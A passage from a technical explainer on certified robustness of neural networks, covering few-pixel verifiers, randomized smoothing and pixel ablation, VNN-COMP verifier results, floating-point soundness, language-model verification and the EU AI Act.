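Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. They used 100 images for each of 11 networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They first removed the images that a network misclassified, then those with a known adversarial example within the budget, most of which they found with a gradient-based attack called σ-zero. They call the remaining cases candidates, though a candidate may still be non-robust.

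At five pixels, FocusBranch certified 641 of the 740 candidates. The improved version of CoVerD certified 375 and the original certified 100.

Certified accuracy also counts the images that were removed, so it differs from the share of candidates. The table adds up the results for the 11 networks, which give 1,100 network-image pairs. The networks misclassified 42 of these pairs.

| Pixel budget | Adversarial example known | Candidates | Certified | Undecided | Certified share of all 1,100 |
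|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 940 | 0 | 85% |
| 4 | 209 | 849 | 839 | 10 | 76% |
| 5 | 318 | 740 | 641 | 99 | 58% |
| 6 | 412 | 646 | 367 | 279 | 33% |

When three pixels can change, verification either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists for every correctly classified image, even though there are 80 million ways to choose three pixels in an MNIST image. At six pixels, it leaves a quarter of cases undecided.

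The comparison with the earlier tools depends on the test conditions. The 30-minute limit is much shorter than the five hours CoVerD's designers allowed, and FocusBranch processes subproblems in batches on the GPU, which the improved CoVerD cannot do. Deng and colleagues therefore reran both tools on one GPU without batching, mostly with budgets of five and six pixels. FocusBranch certified 432 cases and the improved CoVerD 352. The difference came entirely from fully connected networks, where FocusBranch certified 292 cases and the improved CoVerD 197. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch certified slightly fewer, 140 to 155.

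The likely reason, which also weakens the one-pass method, is that if a subproblem leaves even one changed pixel free to be anywhere, that pixel can strongly affect any first-layer unit of a convolutional network. FocusBranch therefore almost always starts at the highest level on these networks, where it works like the improved CoVerD. Its large lead on these networks in the main test comes mainly from batches.

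Small differences in these counts mean little. In a repeated run without batches on one network, FocusBranch's total rose from 15 to 18 and the other tool's fell from 18 to 12. Both tools plan their work using measured running times, which vary slightly from run to run. Deng and colleagues have since changed their planner to prevent this.

They also gave the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. On the six fully connected networks, the solver certified 1,245 cases across the four budgets, compared with 1,235 for the improved CoVerD and 1,599 for FocusBranch. It certified none on the convolutional networks. Five of the six fully connected networks had been specially trained to resist few-pixel changes, which generally makes certificates easier to find.

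All these networks are small by current standards. The largest, an MNIST network, has 34,688 units, and the others have from 384 to just under 5,000. On the largest, Deng and colleagues tested only ten images and three pixels. FocusBranch certified eight of the nine candidates, in 13 minutes on average.

The only CIFAR-10 network has 4,852 units, and they again tested ten images with a budget of three pixels. The network misclassified one image, and four others had known adversarial examples. FocusBranch certified four of the remaining five, three in just over two minutes each and the fourth in 13 minutes, and ran out of time on the last. Three colour pixels are nine varying inputs, which already make the bounds loose enough to leave most of the certification to the mixed-integer solver.

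The first layer of a standard VGG16 has 64 filters, which gives it 65,536 units on an image of this size. That is more than 13 times the total for the CIFAR-10 network, and 12 more convolutions follow. None of these evaluations includes VGG16 or the other networks that Su and colleagues attacked. Other systems run a network many times, with most of the image hidden each time, and take a vote. This works with much larger networks and can certify against changes to a set number of pixels, but the certificate applies to the vote and not to the original network.

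When only one pixel can change, a tester can still combine bounds with enumeration, even for a large network. Bounds may certify many of the 1,024 pixel positions, and the tester can run the network on every 8-bit colour at each of the others. At 10,000 images a second, this takes 28 minutes per position.

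## Certifying with random noise or masking

A tester with only black-box access can still obtain certificates, but for a different classifier. The tester makes thousands of randomly altered copies of an input, runs the network on each, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it. *Position* (2025) calls this voting procedure a smoothed classifier. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network, run once on the original image, may be as easy to attack as before. Because the tester estimates the vote from a sample, the certificate also holds only with a chosen confidence, often 99.9%.

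### Voting under random noise

The standard method is randomised smoothing, in the form given in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It makes noisy copies of an image by adding a separate random amount to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network gives most often to these copies.

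The certificates use ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Within a distance of 1, an attacker can change one value by 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

Let p be the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the winning class, and suppose p is above one half. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change shorter than

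R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a share p of its values below it. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote, R is 0.64.

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and changing the image moves the cloud without altering its shape. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the network mostly sees the same kinds of input. The worst possible network with a given p would put all its wrong answers where the moved cloud gains the most, at the far end in the direction of the move. For this network, a move of length s lowers the winning share to

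Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, a move of 0.5 lowers the share to 61%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Every other network with the same p keeps at least this much of the vote. Since the worst network could exist, nobody can certify a longer distance from p alone.

### Why one unqueried image no longer matters

Testing the vote still works for network B, which fails on a single unqueried image z, because noise has practically no chance of turning an image into exactly z. An attacker can overturn the vote only if the network fails on a large share of a cloud of noisy copies, and a random sample reveals failures that common.

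The added noise also limits the slope, and a tester cannot find such a limit for an arbitrary network from queries alone. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that, for any network, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The tester chose σ and so knows the limit without seeing the weights. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property of smoothing, meaning that for a given perturbation set, the certificate depends only on the vote share.

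The certificate protects people only if the system uses the vote. If a company certifies the vote but runs the network only once on each customer's image, its customers have no guarantee.

### From a sample to a certificate

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the answers for that class.
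3. Calculate a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above 50%, report the class and the radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited distance. If all 100,000 copies agree, the 6.9/n rule for clean samples puts p above 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 3.2σ. To certify longer distances, you mainly need more noise, which hides more of the picture.

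*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies per image. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 86.6% of unaltered images and certified 57.0% of images at radius 0.5, but it certified none at radius 1.0, which is above the limit of 3.2 × 0.25 = 0.8. With σ = 1.0, it was right on only 48.0% of unaltered images but certified 19.3% of images at radius 1.0.

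Their own method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose a noise level for each image. The certificate is valid as long as that choice is the same throughout the certified region, so they certify the choice too and report the smaller of the two radii. This takes about 60% more time. They also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

### Results on ImageNet

Most classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier, so a tester can use the method without retraining the classifier or seeing its weights. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues improved on this by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a network that normally generates images. They ran it for a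 single step per noisy copy, which was faster than running the usual many steps and gave more accurate classifications.

Two later methods use further training. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains one network to produce similar internal values for clean and noisy versions of a picture, so no separate denoiser is needed. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) keeps the diffusion model but searches for noise that it removes badly, then trains the classifier on the resulting pictures.

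The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii, using the best noise level tested for each.

| Method | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
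| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of four to five percentage points. Its lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance, but the 18-point lead at radius 1.5 almost certainly isn't.

These networks are far larger than any in the few-pixel verification tests. Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model with 552 million weights and a classifier with 305 million, without having to analyse either network.

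### Hiding most of the pixels

Gaussian noise is poorly suited to certifying against the one-pixel attack, because changing all three colours of a pixel by their full range moves the image an ℓ2 distance of √3 (about 1.73), where certified accuracy is low. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide pixels instead. They make copies of the image, each of which keeps k of the d pixels, chosen at random, and marks the others as missing. A network trained on such copies classifies each one, and the most common class is the prediction.

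A CIFAR-10 image has d = 1,024 pixels. If k = 75, any particular pixel appears in 75/1,024, or 7.3%, of the possible copies. Changing that pixel doesn't affect the other 92.7%, so the network gives them the same answers. At worst, the winning class loses 7.3 percentage points of the vote, so a class with more than 57.3% keeps its majority. This guarantee holds for every pixel position, every colour and any network.

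If the attacker can change t pixels, the vote can shift by at most the share of copies that contain at least one of them:

Δ = 1 − C(d − t, k) / C(d, k)

The class is safe if its share is above 50% + Δ.

| Pixels changed | Largest shift, in points | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 57.3% |
| 2 | 14.1 | 64.1% |
| 3 | 20.4 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 31.7 | 81.7% |
| 7 | 41.4 | 91.4% |
| 9 | 49.7 | 99.7% |
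| 10 | 53.4 | Impossible |

A class can also be safe without a majority. The worst change moves Δ of the vote from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 2Δ is enough. With one changed pixel, a class with 40% of the vote is safe if no other class has more than 25%.

Missing pixels need an encoding that no colour shares. Levine and Feizi describe each pixel with six numbers, its red, green and blue values and 1 minus each of them, and set all six to zero when the pixel is missing. An earlier scheme by Lee and colleagues filled the hidden positions with random colours, so nothing in the input marked which pixels were real. On MNIST, its median certificate was four pixels, compared with eight for Levine and Feizi's ablation. The median counts misclassified images as failures, so at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified against changes to eight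 pixels. The deterministic verifiers certified only a third of their cases at six pixels, though certifying the original networks, as they did, is harder.

### Certified results for pixel budgets

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* that, without assumptions about the network, no method can certify a larger pixel budget than ablation does from the same vote shares. If the guarantee is instead that the correct class stays among the top few, their bound is within one pixel of the best possible.

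They tested 500 images from each dataset, with 100,000 masked copies per image and 99.9% confidence. Each copy kept 50 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

| Pixels changed | CIFAR-10, ablation | CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | ImageNet, ablation | ImageNet, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 11.8% | 63.4% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 71.8% | 5.6% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 1.8% | 61.8% | 12.0% |
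| 4 | 66.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 63.6% | 0% | 60.8% | 0% |

The one-pixel figure for CIFAR-10 compares well with that of AllConv, an ordinary network, although AllConv is also older. AllConv's accuracy and the attack's success rate imply that it is correct and robust to one-pixel changes on at most about 66% of test images.

The newer method improved on Levine and Feizi's by estimating each class's share of the votes separately, instead of assuming that a single rival could hold all the votes the winner did not receive. This raised one-pixel certified accuracy from 70.4% to 74.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.2% to 63.4% on ImageNet.

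Gaussian noise certifies no ImageNet images against five-pixel changes because the number of samples limits the distance it can certify. Fully changing five pixels moves an image an ℓ2 distance of √15, or 3.87. With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the strongest noise tested, σ = 1.0, can certify a distance of at most 3.81.

Ablation certifies larger budgets on ImageNet because the images have more pixels. Keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels means that one changed pixel affects only 2% of the copies, so the majority rule can certify up to 34 pixels. Levine and Feizi found a median certificate of 33 pixels among correctly classified images, so for many of them the network must have given the same answer on almost every copy. The median was 16 over all 400 test images, including the misclassified ones.

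### What the vote costs

Voting lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used correctly labels 88.6% of ImageNet images by itself, 82.8% with the lightest noise, and 60.0% with the heaviest. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi report 93.0% accuracy for an unprotected network and 78.3% for a vote with 75 visible pixels. Showing 150 pixels raised accuracy to 85.2% but cut the median certificate from seven pixels to four.

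Certifying one input usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 queries. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* reports times from 6 seconds to 52 minutes on newer hardware, depending on the method and the number of copies.

Everyday predictions need fewer copies because the system only has to find the winner. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the system abstain often by pushing the vote close to a tie, even if the true winner doesn't change.

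Some researchers replace the repeated runs with an estimate that takes less computation. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote and corrects its predictions using a set of images whose votes are known. Such a correction normally guarantees only a low average error rate over similar images, which is weaker than a guarantee for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates most of the network by a linear function near the image, which requires access to the network's weights. Its confidence level covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution but not the error in the approximation itself, so its results are not comparable with certificates obtained by querying the network.

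### Radii in high dimension

The formula R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) does not contain the number of colour values, n. A known upper limit on ℓ2 radii multiplies 5/√n by the radius of a ball that holds a share p of the noise. For Gaussian noise of fixed strength, the ball's radius grows roughly as σ√n, so the limit stays at about 5σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues from the factor 1/√n that ℓ2 radii shrink as n grows, but this doesn't follow for such noise.

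The problem does arise for ℓ∞ balls, because the corners of a ball with limit ε are at an ℓ2 distance of ε√n from its centre. The certified ℓ∞ limit is therefore the ℓ2 radius divided by √n, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 certifies changes of only a third of one 8-bit step per value. A limit of 8/255 would need an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2, far larger than any in the table above.

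Other kinds of noise do not solve this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that for a wide class of noise distributions the largest certifiable ℓ∞ limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Stronger noise can raise the limit, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures stay recognisable under more noise. Making a picture four times as wide and high allows about four times the noise, because averaging each 4×4 block of pixels brings the noise back to its original level. But √n also grows fourfold, so the ℓ∞ limit at best stays the same.

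On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of images at radius 1.75, while Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% at 8/255 by training a network for tight interval bounds. For ℓ∞ balls on small images, computing bounds from the weights therefore still gives much better certificates than taking a vote.

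## Reading a certificate

To understand a supplier's claim that an image classifier is "certified robust", a buyer has to ask which images and which changes to them the proof covers, which network it applies to, what arithmetic it assumes and which program produced it.

Many of the examples below come from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the tool must prove or refute within a time limit. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on up to 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them and won, as it had in 2025 (Kaulen et al.). The leading tools all combine linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs.

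### Which inputs

The figures below are for six convolutional networks trained to have tight bounds. For each network, α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
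| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A certified accuracy of 66.04% means that 6,604 of the 10,000 test images have certificates. A new photograph has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it. Even then, because nobody has labelled the photograph, the verifier can prove only that the network's answer stays the same under small changes, not that the answer is correct.

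The last column can change the comparison between two networks. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the program ran out of time on more of its images. The wide network is correct and robust on between 60.28% and 74.61% of the images, and the standard one on between 66.04% and 72.62%, so either could be more robust.

Success rates from the competition are useful for comparing tools, but they are not certified accuracies. They do not give the share of ordinary images on which a network is robust, because images may be chosen or removed based on earlier results. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 competition problems based on these six networks, but 18 of the 60 came from images on which it had previously run out of time. For a benchmark of vision transformers, α,β-CROWN's developers removed images with known adversarial examples and images that a simple method could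 certify.

### Which changes

A certificate for an ℓ∞ ball of 2/255 does not cover a single bright pixel, a rotated picture, a dirty lens or a kind of object missing from the training data. Separate certificates for two kinds of change don't cover the two combined. A network may withstand every one-pixel change and every faint change to the whole image, yet fail when an attacker makes both at once.

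Verifiers can handle other changes if someone describes them precisely, but the permitted range may be tiny. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 problems and found counterexamples for six. The benchmark lets every pixel vary independently over the range of values it takes during the movement, so the 93 proofs cover the real movements, but some of the counterexamples may be pictures that no camera position would produce.

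Good test accuracy does not mean certificates will be available. Another benchmark uses three traffic sign classifiers with accuracies of 82 to 96% on German signs. Its 45 problems use nine images and five ℓ∞ limits. No tool proved robustness for any of them, and α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36.

### Which network

The largest well-known image classifier in the competition is the ImageNet version of VGG16, which has 138 million weights. Its benchmark has 18 problems, which allow changes to anything from one randomly chosen pixel to all 150,528 colour values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per problem.

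These results don't certify VGG16 against the one-pixel attack, because the benchmark fixes the pixel in advance and an attacker can choose any of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image. Checking each pixel separately, at a minute per proof, would take about 35 days for one image. The 18 problems were also selected, so they don't show what share of ImageNet images could be certified.

Memory also limits the size of network a tool can handle. Standard bound propagation programs keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts methods from large-model training so that this data can be spread over several GPUs.

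A certificate applies only to the exact weights that the verifier analysed. If the supplier retrains the network or compresses its weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, the buyer needs a new certificate. Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how easy they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a program that generates test problems, makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its units are unstable while its outputs stay the same. A missing certificate may therefore reflect how the network was built, and does not by itself mean that the network is fragile.

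### Which arithmetic

Most verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each step, so its result can depend on the order of the steps. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, because the numbers the format can store near that value are eight apart. Computing (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

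A dishonest supplier could exploit this. Subtracting the first of these results from 1 gives 0 in exact arithmetic and 1 on the 32-bit machine. A network that multiplied this difference by a large number and added the product to the score of a wrong class would fail only on the 32-bit machine.

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of a machine's calculations and behave differently in response. These networks misled every verifier tested. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard had already found inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers.

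Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. Its bounds are then valid for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues prove that such bounds need not hold for the rounded outputs the network produces in use. They also argue that guaranteeing bounds on those outputs takes much more computation.

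For an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually small and matter mainly when a bound is barely positive. A buyer should therefore ask for the lower bound on the margin as well as the verdict. If the scores are around 10, a bound of 0.1 normally leaves plenty of room for rounding, but a bound of 0.000001 may leave none.

Rounding also makes it hard to judge the competition. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the rules of a problem by a small amount. One tool could then correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" just outside the permitted inputs. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rules:

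- The input must lie within the permitted set exactly.
- The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software.
- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any tool that claimed a proof.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used against another tool's proof.

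The organisers' own software also rounds, so a different machine could give a different verdict in very close cases.

### Which tool

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for an unanswered problem and −150 for an incorrect answer, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. These are the counts for the main track in 2026:

| Tool | Final place | Problems solved | Incorrect answers |
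|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 7 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 8 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

The penalty is weaker than it looks, because a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. Once a tool's total is negative, further errors on that benchmark do not lower its score. Agate had −97,530 points on one benchmark and received a zero for it.

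The last column combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. For a buyer, a false proof is much worse, because it makes a faulty network appear safe. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. α,β-CROWN's only error was on a problem that no other tool settled. Only a valid counterexample from another tool can expose a false proof, so this error was almost certainly an invalid counterexample.

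For the same reason, a false proof can go unnoticed. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT claimed to prove all 200 problems and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On a benchmark of more conventional networks, ACT solved only 49 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN solved 160, and ACT gave incorrect answers elsewhere. ACT may still have an unusually good method for transformers, but its result needs independent checking. The transformer benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false proofs because the known adversarial examples were removed in advance.

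Two benchmarks test for such errors directly. SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. Of its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45, proved 14, and made its one error on the remaining problem. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers. The other benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors and CORA's only error were on this second benchmark.

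A tool can also give correct answers without proving them. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches near the extreme ones. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On the collision avoidance benchmark, it correctly reported that 115 properties held and made no errors, but none of those verdicts is a certificate.

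### Proofs that a second program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it once. A verdict of "robust" usually comes with no such easy check, so the buyer has to trust the verifier, which may be large and complicated. Vibecheck's developers, for instance, wrote their verifier in two months using an AI coding agent. It made no detected errors, but that alone doesn't prove its code is correct.

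A proof-producing verifier also outputs a record of its reasoning, which a smaller program can check. For branch and bound, the record could list every split, together with the slopes and multipliers that give each part a positive bound. The checker would then:

1. confirm that the parts together cover the whole perturbation set;
2. confirm that every straight line used in a part is a valid bound on its ReLU;
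3. add up the terms and confirm that the margin's lower bound is positive.

In the earlier example of branch and bound, adding x₁ − x₂ with a multiplier of 1 to the formula x₂ − x₁ + 0.3 gave a bound of 0.3. Finding that multiplier may require a search, but checking it takes one addition. The program that checks it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding and be short enough for people to inspect thoroughly.

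These records may be very large, since hard cases can have hundreds of thousands of parts. A checked proof also doesn't remove the difference between the exact network and the rounded one in use. Ladner and colleagues cite growing research on such proofs and see requiring proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal.

### What can be certified about language models

Language models are much harder to certify than image classifiers, partly because text has no simple equivalent of a small change to a picture. There are also far too many texts to test one by one, so *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that practical verification needs input sets with a structure that a program can exploit, such as all texts that fit a given pattern.

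Verifiers with access to the weights often work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They let these numbers vary slightly and track the resulting set through the layers. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), for example, describes such a set as a zonotope, which has the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …

where c is the centre, each g is a direction and each β can be anything from −1 to 1. Zonotopes preserve relations that intervals lose. If x = β₁ and y = β₂, then half the sum of x + y and x − y is β₁ again, which ranges from −1 to 1. Intervals gave −2 to 2 for the same calculation.

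Ladner and colleagues cite Duong, Le and Nguyen's 2026 paper *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*. An abstract domain is a way of describing sets of values, for example as intervals or zonotopes. The field as a whole is still working towards verifying large models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA, a verifier based on zonotopes, to language models, and notes that verifiers that scale to large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

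*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests methods for certifying attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, in early layers of two versions of the 2019 model GPT-2, one with 124 million weights and the larger GPT-2 medium. CROWN did better than intervals on small models but worse on the 124-million-weight GPT-2, so a method's success on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

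A certificate for embeddings can be hard to interpret. Most points near a word's embedding do not correspond to any word, and a synonym may lie outside the certified region. A prompt can also change in ways that are not small movements of its embeddings, such as when a user adds a sentence.

Other work certifies something simpler than the full model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts the part of GPT-2 that performs a particular task and replaces pieces of it with programs that a solver can analyse. The proof covers only this modified part, because verifying all of GPT-2 with a solver remains intractable. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts randomised smoothing to language models that route each token through only some of their components. As with images, the certificate applies to the vote over altered inputs, not to a single run.

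Verifiers can handle small text classifiers. One competition benchmark uses networks with 128 hidden units that detect inputs such as questions about whether a chatbot is human or requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the smallest box that contains them. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. The proofs cover the small classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

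No current method can certify that a leading language model will never give dangerous instructions. These models are too large for existing verifiers, and nobody has a formal definition that covers every dangerous answer. Developers can still prove narrower properties of the software around a model, such as that a filter blocks every command on a fixed list.

### Do small-ball guarantees matter for safety?

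One objection to ℓ∞ balls and pixel budgets is that they exclude most real failures. Real images contain fog, unfamiliar objects and unusual angles, and an attacker who can replace the whole picture has no reason to change it only slightly. The team behind Marabou, another verifier, proposed a benchmark partly because researchers have studied such real-world changes less. In the benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier tries to certify the classifier over the generator's outputs. Several tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64. But those proofs are relevant to real handwriting only if the generator produces realistic slants.

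The case for small-ball guarantees is that they are precise and rule out a definite kind of failure. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, has a benchmark network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor data. The company wants methods that can help such networks gain approval for use in aviation. In the benchmark's robustness problems, between two and 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40%. Seven tools settled all 62 problems in the benchmark, some of which cover requirements other than robustness.

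A guarantee is most useful when the perturbation set matches a real hazard. Sensor errors of up to 40% can be one, so a proof that the estimate stays within limits is directly useful. For photographs, 2/255 is less than 1% of the brightness range, and most conditions that worry a carmaker change the image by more than that. A certificate is still good evidence that the network withstands faint, deliberate changes, but it should count for little in deciding whether the car can recognise pedestrians in fog.

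### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples. The article doesn't require a mathematical proof, specify a perturbation set or set a minimum certified accuracy. A provider could use certificates as evidence, alongside attack tests, input filters and monitoring.

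This duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.
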